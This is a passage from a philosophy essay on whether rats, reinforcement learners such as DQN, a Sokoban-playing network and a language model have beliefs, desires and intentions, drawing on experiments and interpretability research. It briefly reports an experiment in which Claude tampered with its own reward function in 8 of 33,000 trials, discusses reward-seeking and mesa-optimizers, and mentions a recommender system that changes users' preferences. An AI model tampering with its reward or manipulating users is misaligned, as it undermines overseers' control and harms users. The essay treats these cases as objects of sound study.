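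Balleine and colleagues report that incentive learning also often matters for food that has been paired with illness. In several experiments, one pairing of sugar with illness made thirsty rats press less for the sugar only if they tasted it again afterward and found out that it was now disgusting. If illness simply turned the taste of sugar into a warning, the pairing alone should have been enough to stop them from working for it. Blaisdell thinks that Adams sometimes failed to find a devaluation effect in his early work because the rats had no chance to taste the food again.

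Rescorla, however, found that pairing a food with illness once could reduce an action even if the rats didn't taste the food again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the difference lay in how close the action was to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, and rewarded the sequence with sugar water in a single session. Eight rats were injected with lithium chloride immediately afterwards, and the other eight six hours later, which was too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as much. In a follow-up experiment, tasting the sugar again after the illness reduced the first action but not the second.

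Their explanation is that actions close to the food depend partly on the same sort of conditioning that makes a pigeon peck at a signal, while earlier actions depend on the value that the rat has learned from experience. If so, a drop in the action just before the food is weaker evidence of belief and desire than it first seems. The two-lever experiment with salty and lemon-flavored solutions is harder to explain this way, because the rats distinguished between the levers even though both were part of the same situation.

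Incentive learning is a problem for Dretske's theory of desire. A thirsty rat should be receptive to sugar water before it has ever drunk any while thirsty, so by Dretske's definition it already has a pure desire for it. But the rat doesn't work any harder for sugar water, even though it knows how to get some. It acquires the desire that guides its pressing later, when it drinks sugar water while thirsty. Drinking doesn't create this desire by rewarding the press, because the rat can learn the drink's value without pressing anything.

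So the rats' behavior supports the view that desires come from learning, though the learning is different from recruitment. Pober's theory fits their behavior better because it ties desire to the reward an animal has learned to expect. A rat that has never drunk sugar water while thirsty is much like Marge before she tried frog legs.

Another interpretation is that the rat may want relief from thirst without having to learn to, and learns by drinking sugar water that it provides relief. Its desire for sugar water would then be instrumental, and the learning would have given it a belief. The experiments don't clearly favor either interpretation. On both, however, the rat has to try sugar water while thirsty, whereas a person could work out beforehand that a drink would help. Someone who had only ever drunk lemonade with meals, and then became thirsty on a walk, could infer that lemonade would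 help because they know it is mostly water.

### Can associations add up to a belief and a desire?

Passing the test may show less than Heyes and Dickinson hoped. In 2009 Sanne de Wit and Dickinson described how associations, the links that conditioning produces, could make an animal pass. In the model they favored, the sight of the lever gives the rat a weak urge to press. This activates its representation of pressing, which activates a representation of the pellets that pressing has produced, which in turn acts on an incentive system. This system strengthens the urge until the rat presses if the pellets are currently worth having, and suppresses the urge if they are not. The rat therefore stops pressing as soon as it has learned that the pellets are bad, even though nothing in the model looks like a sentence or an argument.

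In *Rational or associative?*, Papineau and Heyes discuss the same kind of model for Japanese quail. In an experiment by Akins and Zentall, quail watched another quail work a lever with its beak or its feet. They later copied its method, but only if they had seen it get food. One natural explanation is that they wanted food and believed the method would get it. Another is that, because quail often feed together, the sight of another bird eating had become rewarding in itself and strengthened a blind tendency to copy.

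Papineau and Heyes suggest a way to test whether the birds are copying blindly. Each method of working the lever would produce a different food, and the watching birds would eat their fill of one food before their turn. If they then avoided the method that had produced that food, this would rule out blind copying. Associations could still explain the result, since the birds could have linked each method to its food, and their lack of appetite for one food could block the method linked to it.

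This would undermine the test only if an animal couldn't have both associations and beliefs. Beliefs have to consist of something, and Fred's presumably consist of connections among neurons. Papineau and Heyes point out that an animal that has learned that an action leads to food in certain circumstances can quite naturally be said to carry that information. The information combines with the animal's perception of the circumstances and its drive for food to produce the action, much as a person's premises lead to a decision. De Wit and Dickinson likewise meant their model to capture the psychology of belief and desire, not to replace it.

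The model is more than an indicator-response mapping because one part can change while the rest stays the same. The pellets can lose their value without affecting the link from pressing to pellets, and the rat can learn that the lever now delivers something else without any change in how much it likes pellets. The associative explanation therefore seems to show how a simple belief and a simple desire could be built. It also shows how limited they could be. Papineau and Heyes note that an animal may associate the sight of another animal's action with that animal's reward and still be unable to use this information when it is hungry itself. It has the information, but in a part of the system that doesn't guide its own actions.

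Passing the test also doesn't show that the rat's belief has parts. Shea and colleagues illustrate this with a restaurant where customers order dishes by number. The number 142 means Sichuan beef with rice, and 147 means beef in oyster sauce with noodles. The cook can fill both orders, but no part of either number stands for beef, so the cook can't tell from the numbers alone that both dishes need it. The rat's information that the lever brings pellets could also lack parts. It would then be enough for deciding whether to press, but it would not give the rat separate ideas of the lever and the pellets to use in other thoughts.

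Maze experiments provide somewhat better evidence that rats can put what they know to a new use. Blaisdell describes a 1930 experiment in which Tolman and Honzik let rats wander through a maze of 15 linked junctions with no food at the end. On the eleventh trial, some of these rats found food there. On the twelfth, they made about as few wrong turns as rats that had found food every time. They had apparently learned the layout before it was of any use to them, whereas recruitment needs a reward. They then used that knowledge when there was something they wanted, as Fred does with his belief about the fridge.

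Shea and colleagues also cite recordings by Johnson and Redish (2007) from rats that had stopped to choose between two routes. Certain cells in a rat's brain normally fire when the rat is in a particular place. Before the rats moved, the cells for places along one route became active, then the cells for places along the other. This is preliminary evidence of forward search, which means choosing an action by working out and comparing the likely results of several options.

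## An image classifier and an Atari player

Experimenters have to infer from a rat's behavior whether it presses a lever out of habit or to get the food. Engineers have to infer less about an artificial neural network, because they choose how it learns and can read every number in it.

### Labeling a panda

Butlin begins with AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, determine what it does with an input. AlexNet gives each category a probability for the picture it receives. During training, for each picture in turn, a program compares these probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the weights so that the correct label would get a higher probability next time.

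After some training, pictures of pandas produce a certain pattern of activity inside AlexNet that makes the network give "panda" a high probability. Training has kept the weights that link the pattern to the label because the pattern correlates with the presence of pandas. So AlexNet meets all three of Dretske's conditions for behavior governed by thought. By this standard, labeling the picture is an action, and the pattern is at least a proto-belief that there is a panda.

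Yet AlexNet isn't pursuing anything. Butlin compares it to the heart, which has a function and can perform it well or badly without being an agent.

AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback specifies the correct output. If the picture shows a panda, the training program pushes AlexNet toward "panda" whether it answered "panda" or "bear". Nothing that results from the answer affects the training, and the answer doesn't affect which picture comes next. The rat's pressing, by contrast, grew stronger because of what it produced. Dretske's theory of desire depends on outcomes that strengthen the behavior that led to them, and AlexNet's training includes none. AlexNet therefore fits his account of belief but not his account of desire.

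### Dretske's doubt about machines

In *Can intelligence be artificial?*, Dretske (1993) denied that anything artificial could be genuinely intelligent. According to Butlin, Dretske argued that genuine intelligence has to be a product of learning, and that nothing can be both artificial and a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* had mentioned learning in neural networks.

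Butlin's surprise seems justified. Engineers wrote AlexNet's learning rule, but nobody designed the panda pattern or connected it to the label. Similarly, people bred the laboratory rat and built its box, but the rat still learned to press the lever.

In *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) instead distinguishes machines that learn from machines that don't. In an ordinary computer, four binary digits might stand for an operation and the next four for a memory location, but only because an engineer designed the machine to treat them that way. A network that adjusts its own weights could have states whose meaning doesn't come from an engineer, and Grzankowski thinks Dretske's theory shows how.

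*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to Dretske, argues that even states installed by a designer might qualify. A state can exist in a machine before it represents anything, so an engineer could build in states "destined" to become representations. For example, a robot might leave the factory with a panda detector that came to represent pandas only once the robot had dealings with them. Whether or not this argument works, Dretske's theory doesn't seem to exclude artificial beliefs. If AlexNet has beliefs by the theory's standard, the theory may be too permissive.

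### Learning from the score

Butlin's other main example is DQN (Deep Q-Network), which learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do. It takes the pixels on the screen as input and outputs joystick moves. Its engineers trained it on one game at a time, and when they trained it on a new game, it lost the ability to play the previous one.

DQN learns by reinforcement learning, which means learning from numerical rewards, in this case changes in the game score. Its training differs from AlexNet's because it never supplies the best move, and because each move affects what appears on the screen next. A move that scores nothing may be the only way to reach a part of the game with many points.

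DQN copes with this by a method called Q-learning. Q(*s*, *a*) stands for an estimate of all the reward that will follow if the player takes action *a* in situation *s* and plays well from then on. After each action, the learner calculates an error and uses it to correct the estimate:

error = *R* + γ Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)

new Q(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) + α × error

*R* is the reward the learner has just received, and Q(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate, α, sets how far each error moves the estimate. The learner adds the reward to the discounted new estimate, compares the total with its old estimate, and moves the old estimate part of the way toward the total. The error extends the formula for the rat's learning signal, *r* − *e*, by adding the reward the learner still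 expects. This addition can explain why the monkeys' dopamine neurons came to respond to the light that predicted juice.

Suppose that in some game, opening a door scores nothing but leads to treasure worth 10 points, while picking up a coin scores 2 points and leads nowhere. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. When the learner first takes the treasure, the error is 10, so its estimate for taking the treasure rises to 1. The next time it opens the door, the error is 0.9 times that estimate, or 0.9, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 0.09. After many rounds, the estimates approach 10 for the treasure, 9 for the door and 2 for the coin, so the learner opens the door instead of picking up the coin.

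Butlin proposes that an agent must learn to produce its outputs selectively, as Dretske required, and that this learning must also be sensitive to how outputs contribute to success over a whole series of interactions with the environment. AlexNet's learning lacks this sensitivity. DQN learns to open the door because of what comes later, so on his account it is an agent.

The proposal makes agency depend on history. Someone could record what DQN does on every screen and use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. The copy would open the door too, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because it was trained only to match the recorded moves. Butlin also accepts that a perfect replica of a person, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first.

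This may be a reasonable way to define agency, but it doesn't show that DQN's states can do anything that the copy's can't. Butlin explicitly distinguishes having a goal in this sense from acting in a goal-directed rather than habitual way. A system could therefore be an agent by Butlin's definition and still fail the devaluation test.

### Three more presses

Suppose a Q-learner can either press a lever, which has a cached value of 1.0, or pull a chain, which has a cached value of 0.8. It always chooses the action with the higher value. Each action ends the trial, so there is no future reward to count. Pressing has always brought pellets, but the pellets now become worthless, so the reward for pressing is 0. The learning rate is 0.1.

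| Press | Value before | Reward | Error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.81 | 0.729 |

The lever's value falls below 0.8 only after the third press, and the learner then switches to the chain. A system that stored which outcome each action brings and looked up what that outcome is currently worth would compare 0 with 0.8 and pull the chain at once.

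The number of extra presses depends on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.5, the learner would switch after one press, and at 0.01 it would take 23. But no learning rate could reduce the number to zero, because the value of pressing changes only when the learner presses.

The learner would do even worse in the test that Adams and Dickinson gave their rats, in which the lever delivered nothing. Every press would bring a reward of 0, so the learner would press equally often whether or not the pellets had gone bad. Rats whose pellets had gone bad behaved differently from rats whose pellets were still good, and a cached value can't explain that.

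If the chain's outcome became worth 2.0 instead, the learner would keep pressing the lever and never encounter the change, unless it sometimes tried an action at random.

A change in a reward takes longer to affect the learner's choices when the reward comes at the end of a sequence. If the treasure behind the door became worthless, the estimate for taking it would have to fall before the estimate for opening the door could fall. If the estimates had reached 10 for taking the treasure, 9 for opening the door and 2 for taking the coin, the learner would open the door 28 times before it tried the coin.

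A cached value doesn't specify which outcome the learner wants. The value would still be 1.0 if pressing the lever had brought sugar water worth as much as the pellets. Training combined what the lever delivers and how good that is into one number, and the Q-learner can't recover either fact from it. Fred can stop wanting beer and still believe that it is in the fridge, but the Q-learner has no separate belief about what the lever delivers that could remain if it stopped wanting the outcome.

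DQN is more sophisticated than this. Its network calculates a value for each move from the pixels instead of looking it up in a table, so it can respond sensibly to screens it has never seen. But each value is only an estimate of future points. If red ships stopped scoring, a person who read the new rules could start ignoring them immediately, while DQN would first have to shoot some and get no points. It could adjust at once only if something on the screen marked the change and it had already learned how to play when that mark appeared. The mark would then work like hunger in Papineau's apple-shaking animal, as a switch between sets of learned links.

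### Whose desire is it?

A system might want something even if it can't work out how to get it. According to Schroeder's reward theory of desire, which he developed from Dretske's account, wanting something means representing it in a way that drives learning. In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan argues that some reinforcement learners plausibly have desires in this sense. Tan's examples are actor-critic systems, in which one part chooses actions and another predicts reward and uses its prediction errors to train the first.

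Tan needs to show that something can be a reward without giving pleasure, because a program may feel none. In a 1991 experiment, people addicted to heroin could earn an injection by pressing a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes. They did this for as little as 3.75 milligrams of morphine, a dose that people in another study had rated as worthless, but not for salt water. If Tan is right that they got no pleasure from the dose, a system can treat something as a reward without enjoying it. This removes one obstacle to desire in machines, though the addicts had many other desires, and their lives gave us reasons unrelated to learning signals to attribute desires to them.

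DQN presents a further problem, because its reward comes from outside the network. When a rat eats a pellet, the rat's own brain responds to the food and produces the learning signal. In DQN, the game calculates the score, and a training program uses it to correct the network's weights. The score may also be visible on the screen, but the network's processing of those pixels doesn't produce the reward. Engineers also often stop the training once a system plays well enough. Its weights then stay fixed, which amounts to a learning rate of zero, and at that rate the learner in the lever example would press for worthless pellets forever.

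If the desire belongs to the network alone, it is hard to see how it could outlast training. Schroeder's theory requires an organization that can still produce learning, and a fixed network doesn't have one. Dretske treats a pure desire as receptivity to reward, but once the weights are fixed, no outcome can strengthen anything in the network. Its earlier receptivity could still explain how it came to play as it does. But that receptivity is no more a present desire than a thirst Fred had last year, which wouldn't explain why he is walking to the kitchen now.

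Butlin thinks that a system with fixed weights is still an agent, because its outputs result from the right kind of learning. This is reasonable for action, since the causes of an action can lie in the past. The reasoning is less convincing for desire, which is supposed to be part of the agent's present state.

The network and the training program together come closer to what Schroeder's theory requires, because they include both the reward and the learning signal. This larger system would presumably want points. But it would stop wanting them as soon as the engineers switched off the training program, even though the network would keep playing exactly as before. If the desire can disappear without changing the play, the theory doesn't explain much about why the network plays.

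Perhaps the only desire is the engineers' desire for a program that gets high scores. A reward function could express what the designer wants without the system wanting anything. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) treats goals sometimes as the agent's own desires and sometimes as its designer's.

There is still a case for attributing desire to the fixed network. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) suggests that a system's learned inclinations to act might amount to wanting even when it is receiving no reward and isn't learning. Pober's theory, which ties desire to expected reward, also supports this, since a fixed DQN still calculates how much reward to expect before it moves. But Pober also required the brain to associate this expectation with the particular thing the animal wants, and a cached value doesn't include that association. The fixed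 network therefore ranks its possible moves without wanting anything in particular, and on balance it seems best to attribute the desire to neither the network nor the larger system.

### What reward does to a network

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner disputes the claim, common among people who work on reinforcement learning, that a trained system is trying to maximize its reward. He argues that reward shapes a network by strengthening whatever processes led to the reward, and that the network need not aim at reward or represent it at all.

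Turner imagines a person training an AI to put trash in a can. Whenever the AI does so, the person presses a button that strengthens the processes that were active in the network as it picked up the trash, such as recognizing a can. Later the AI becomes able to understand that the button changes its own network. It could then press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason to expect that it would, because its training has strengthened processes related to trash, not to the button.

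One objection is that training selects networks that get a lot of reward, so it should produce networks that seek reward. Turner replies that evolution selected animals that left many descendants without making them all want descendants. Selecting for one thing also selects for whatever goes along with it. If a network gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors networks that seek red objects just as much as networks that seek reward. As with the monarchs and viceroys, nothing in the training determines which of these the network desires.

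Turner's essay is about methods that directly adjust a network's tendencies to act. DQN instead estimates future reward and picks the move with the highest estimate. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, the writer Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection has some force for DQN, because its choices depend on estimates of reward.

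A useful test is Turner's definition of a reward optimizer as a system that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. If DQN happened on a move that raised its score without playing properly, its estimate for that move would rise, and it would come to prefer it. But it would first have to happen on that move or a similar one, whereas a person who wants money can think of robbing a bank without ever having robbed one. Some learners are mathematically guaranteed to end up with the behavior that brings the most reward, but Turner points out that the conditions for this don't hold in the real world, where an AI that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

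One argument in Turner's essay, which Turner has since dropped, was that a system early in training couldn't yet have thoughts about reward for the training to strengthen. Language models learn about reward from text before any reinforcement learning starts, so Turner now thinks training is more likely to produce systems that seek reward for its own sake, but still doesn't expect this to happen spontaneously. Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude gradually toward tampering with Claude's own reward function, and Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. A system that sought reward for its own sake would at least have a concept of reward, whereas DQN has only numbers that track it.

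de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, makes a related distinction for people and animals. Reward has to provide a simple signal for learning, and it is also supposed to be what the agent is trying to get, and de Font-Reaulx thinks these are separate things. On this proposal, a reward signal is evidence of how valuable something is, much as the signal from the retina is evidence of how far away an object is. Other evidence can then change a desire directly. Someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, without having to eat it first. This is the kind of change that the Q-learner couldn't make when its pellets became worthless.

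### Intentions without plans

In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) argue that learners like DQN can have intentions even though they never plan. Such learners are called model-free because they have no model of what their actions will bring about. Ashton and Franklin are partly concerned with the law, where offenses such as fraud depend on intent. If no algorithm could intend anything, these laws would be hard to apply to algorithms.

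Ashton and Franklin take their main definition from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. A person acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if they want it, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a learner wants whatever its reward function favors. If one action led to the favored outcome more often than another during training, the learner became more likely to choose it, and they argue that this could count as acting on a belief about what the action does. But they admit that this may be "stretching belief too far," since the learner doesn't know what its action will lead to. The devaluation example supports their doubt, because the learner needs three more presses to stop working for pellets it no longer wants. If it believed that pressing brought pellets, it would stop sooner.

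Ashton and Franklin also point out that people do many things intentionally without thinking about them. Someone who drives the same way to work every day doesn't plan each turn. But the philosopher Markus Schlosser, whose work they use here, requires that the person formed a relevant conscious intention at some point, even long ago, as the driver did when first deciding to go that way. A Q-learner may start by choosing moves at random, and it need never have had an intention that later became a habit.

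Another of Duff's tests is whether the agent would consider the action a failure if a given effect didn't occur. Ashton and Franklin propose applying it to learners by looking for something like disappointment. This is a better idea, because the error of −1.0 after the first press does reflect a worse outcome than expected. But if the lever delivered sugar water worth 1.0 instead of pellets, the error would be 1.0 − 1.0 = 0. The learner would show no disappointment at the missing pellets, so the test gives us no reason to say it intended to get them. A network that no longer learns also doesn't need to calculate an error at all.

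Ashton and Franklin end by suggesting, more cautiously, that perhaps we can call such a learner intentional only when we consider it together with the environment that trained it. Their example is a recommender system that learns to keep users engaged. If it can do this only by changing what they like, Ashton and Franklin would say that it may intend to change users' preferences. A court might well find this useful, since the training data could show which outcomes the system's rewards depended on. But the system doesn't consult that data when it chooses what to recommend.

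## A network that learned to plan in Sokoban

A learner that has only cached values must try an action again to find out that it no longer brings reward. Engineers can avoid this by building in a planner, which has a model of what each action does and a procedure for searching through that model. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network with neither built in. It learned the puzzle game Sokoban from reward alone, but it played as if it were planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of the same design to find out whether it was planning.

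### Boxes that nobody can pull

A Sokoban player has to get four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight board with walls. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable.

The player loses 0.01 points for each move. Pushing a box onto a target earns 1 point, pushing it off again loses 1, and getting all four boxes onto targets earns another 10. Solving a level in 30 moves therefore earns 4 + 10 − 0.3 = 13.7 points. A player that puts three boxes on targets but traps the fourth, then walks around until the level ends after about 120 moves, earns 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 points.

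Each of the network's three layers stores a grid laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square. The network carries these numbers over from one move to the next and runs through all three layers three times before every move. After 250 million moves of training, it solved 97.3 percent of levels that were not in its training data. Its weights stayed fixed after training.

The network does better if researchers make it stand still for a few steps before its first move. This would be surprising if it only reacted to the board, because waiting doesn't change the board. Bush and colleagues tested the effect on levels with one box and target at the entrance to a corridor and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a point immediately but permanently blocks the corridor. When the corridor was two squares long, the network solved at least half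 of these levels without waiting. When it was 14 squares long, the network had to wait three steps to do as well.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that their own copy of the network sometimes gained time to plan by walking in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though every step lowered its score. When the researchers made it stand still for six steps at the start, about three quarters of these early circles disappeared.

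### Reading the routes

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a feature from a network's internal activity. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two features of each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The possible values of each are up, down, left, right and never. Each probe used only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer, so it had 5 × 32 = 160 weights and could hardly have computed a route itself.

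They scored the probes using F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a probe finds most of the squares in a category and is usually right about the ones it picks. In the second layer, the probes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions of box pushes, and about 0.82 for the player's steps. Probes trained instead on the board itself, using each square and its eight neighbors, scored only about 0.4 for box pushes. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, a similar probe could predict over 90 percent of box pushes 50 moves ahead.

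If we draw the probes' outputs on the board as arrows, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. As the network runs through its layers, arrows spread forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet, often along several routes at once. In one level, the first arrows led a box down a corridor to the nearest target, where it would have cut the player off from another box. A few passes later, a longer route had replaced those arrows. In other levels, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, and then one route changed to end at a free target.

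The arrows predict what the player will do, and they may also direct it. If so, they are more like intentions, which Millikan said both direct and describe, than like Fred's belief that there is beer in the fridge.

### Altering the routes

A probe can detect information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the network's activity to see whether its behavior would change too. They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short route, which the network normally took, or a long one. They added the pattern that means "never" to the squares along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. The network then took the long route and solved the level in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on which layer they altered. Random patterns of similar size had the same result in about 30 percent of cases,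 so some of the effect came from simply disturbing the network.

In another 200 levels, a box could take either a short or a long route. Here the alterations worked in 56 to 81 percent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 percent for random patterns. The researchers had marked only the first push of the long route, and the network computed the rest of the route.

Alterations could also make the network play better. Without extra time, it solved none of another 200 corridor levels. But adding an arrow in the second layer that led the player into the corridor often made the network push the first box out of the way and solve the level.

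Taufeeque and colleagues had less success on difficult levels not designed for the purpose. Changing the arrow for a box had the intended effect 49 percent of the time. The success rate rose to 82.5 percent when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously ruining the level. Changing the arrow for the player worked only 7 percent of the time. They suspected that some changes failed because they had altered one square while the activity at other squares still matched the old route. Once they stopped interfering, the network usually returned to a better plan.

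### Could it be a shortcut?

A skeptic could say that the network has only learned many links between features of the board and moves, and that these links produce something that looks like a plan. The alterations don't refute this by themselves. A finished plan is a direction for each square, which the network follows when the player or a box gets there, so the plan is itself a kind of indicator-response mapping. Changing a direction changes one of the links, so the skeptic would also expect the move to change.

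A conditioned rat presses the lever when the light comes on because reward strengthened the link between the light and the press. The network linked a certain square on a new board to a push to the left by using the board's layout, shortly before the link was needed. Reward had never strengthened that particular link.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how this happens. Each of the network's channels holds one number for every square on the board. One channel, for example, is active at the squares from which a box will go left. The weights between channels pass this activity to the next square in the same direction, where the box would be after the push. At a wall the activity becomes negative, and the negative activity spreads back along the route and erases it, so another route can grow. When the researchers made the activity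 at some wall squares positive in one level, the network's route went through the wall.

Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold routes. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier moves reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. The network had trained only on ten-by-ten boards (counting the outer walls), but after the researchers strengthened the weights that extend routes, it solved a 40-by-40 level. Shortcuts learned on small boards seem unlikely to explain this result.

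The network can also change its plan in the middle of a level. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route, the network found another way around without first pushing a box against the wall. But when they opened a better route by removing a wall, it sometimes kept to the old one. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that moving the player by one square could change the chosen route for no good reason. So the network probably uses some shortcuts, but it uses them while planning, as people do.

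### Comparing one route with another

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that artificial reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. He adds that learners that use a model of their environment for forward search are capable of what "may reasonably be called action for reasons." This makes sense, because a system that works out where a move leads before making it has something like a means-end belief.

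How engineers trained the Sokoban network doesn't settle whether it qualifies. The forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* links learning with a model of the environment to goal-directed behavior, and learning without one to habit. A commenter replies that powerful systems trained without a model also seem goal-directed. The Sokoban network supports the reply, since it started without a model and learned part of one. Its weights capture where a push will move a box and that walls stop boxes, though they may not predict everything else about the next position.

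Forward search also involves comparing the results of several actions, which is harder to establish. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by Erik Jenner and colleagues, had reported that the network Leela looks ahead in many tactical positions. Its choice of move was unusually sensitive to changes they made to its activity at the squares where later moves of a winning sequence would land. But they studied only one line of play at a time and didn't test whether Leela compares different lines.

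Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that Leela considers several move sequences and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. But the network may not play the move it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solutions the network seems to find and then lose, and concludes that learned expectations about good moves can override look-ahead. Sheba the chimpanzee may have had a similar problem when choosing between the dishes of candy.

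In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the Sokoban network does not choose between plans by comparing their values. By 2025 they had found that it does have a way of choosing. When two routes for a box compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

They then tested what makes a route stronger. They started the network with two partly finished routes for one box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each needing two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the long one. When the long route needed three more squares and the short one needed two, it chose the short one. The network therefore usually takes whichever route connects first. That is normally the shorter one, but a route's strength doesn't represent how many moves it takes.

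This is a crude comparison, and someone who thinks forward search requires weighing outcomes could say that the network doesn't search. But people often act for reasons in much the same way. A driver who takes the first route home that comes to mind, without checking whether it is the fastest, still takes it because it leads home. The network pushes a box left because this begins a route to a target, and it would push the box elsewhere if a wall blocked that route. That seems enough to satisfy the idea behind Butlin's argument, at least for beliefs.

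### An aim that never changes

Fred goes to the kitchen because of a desire as well as a belief, and it is much less clear that the network has anything like a desire. Every level it has played has rewarded the same thing, and training gave it weights that build routes backward from the targets. The aim of getting boxes onto targets is therefore built into the planning process, and the network may have no separate state that represents it.

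Bush and colleagues also tried levels with no player on the board. Arrows still connected the boxes to the targets, although nothing could push the boxes, and in some levels the arrows later disappeared. The researchers took this as evidence that the network searches for plans that achieve the goal of connecting boxes and targets. But it also suggests that the search starts whenever there are boxes and targets, whether or not there is anything to gain, whereas people don't plan a route to every beer they see.

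The network's aim stays the same even though the targets are in different places in each level, just as Fred gains a belief but keeps the same desire when he learns that the beer is in the garage. The network has channels that mark where the targets are, and a state that marks a target may both describe the square and direct a box to it, like one of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu states. The network has only ever had to put boxes on targets, so nothing in its training required it to separate describing from directing.

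The network would also gain little by separating them, as the calculation about ten foods showed for an animal with only one aim. It needs a flexible way of finding routes, because there are far too many possible boards for it to learn a response to each. But it doesn't need a separate record of its goal, because the goal never changes.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, a system that has learned to pursue goals through its own internal reasoning. They point out that it values routes differently from the training reward, which deducted points for every move. So the network has its own standard for choosing between routes. But nobody has shown that it could lose its goal without also losing its knowledge of how to move boxes.

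The network has passed something like one of the two tests psychologists use on rats, since it changed its plans when a new wall meant a push would no longer lead to a target. The other test, which changes the value of the outcome, would require changing the network's aim without retraining it. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in a network of the same design that plays a version of Pac-Man, but that network was trained separately.

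Withholding points would not work as a test, because the network no longer learns from them. Nor can researchers give it a new aim in a prompt, as they could with a language model, because it receives only the board. They could instead train a new network with red and blue boxes, red and blue targets, and an extra input that specifies the task. Suppose it learned to put red boxes on red targets under one instruction and blue boxes on blue targets under another. This might show only that the input switches between two fixed aims, much as hunger and threat switch between the learned links of Papineau's apple-shaking animal. A better test would combine parts of the two instructions to ask for red boxes on blue targets. If the network planned sensible routes the first time, it would be using what it had learned about walls and boxes for an aim that training had never rewarded.

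Researchers could also try to change the existing network's aim by altering its internal activity. They would have to make the routes lead somewhere else while the network still represented the targets correctly. If they only added the pattern for a target to an empty square, a box might go there just because the network wrongly represented the square as a target. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict which target would receive the next box, but altering the activity it read had the intended effect only 4.6 percent of the time, or 13.2 percent in the best case. The probe may have picked out the wrong activity, or the network may have no separate state for its current aim.

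## A language model that combines two facts

The Sokoban network uses everything it has learned only to get boxes onto targets. A language model has learned about almost everything people write about, and its users draw on that information for many purposes. It is therefore a better place to look for information that can serve as a premise in many different pieces of reasoning, which Evans found missing in the rat.

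A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. It learns much as AlexNet did, except that the correct answer is the token that comes next in a training passage. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

A model trained like this might complete "The capital of Texas is" with "Austin" because of a single learned link, much as the trained rat presses the lever when the light comes on. But if the information can serve as a premise, the model should also be able to answer questions that require combining it with something else the model has learned.

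### By way of Texas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is." The model correctly outputs "Austin." A person would probably reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorized a similar sentence.

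To find out, Lindsey and colleagues built a second network that approximately copies the model's internal activity. It uses 30 million units called features, many of which each respond to one recognizable topic. In the copy, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features and features for capitals then together activated features that make the model output "Austin."

The copy might work differently from the original model, so the researchers also altered the original's activity. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features that prepare the model to name a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model said something that wasn't a capital. Finally, they replaced the Texas features with the California features that had been active when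 the model answered the same question about Oakland, and the model said "Sacramento."

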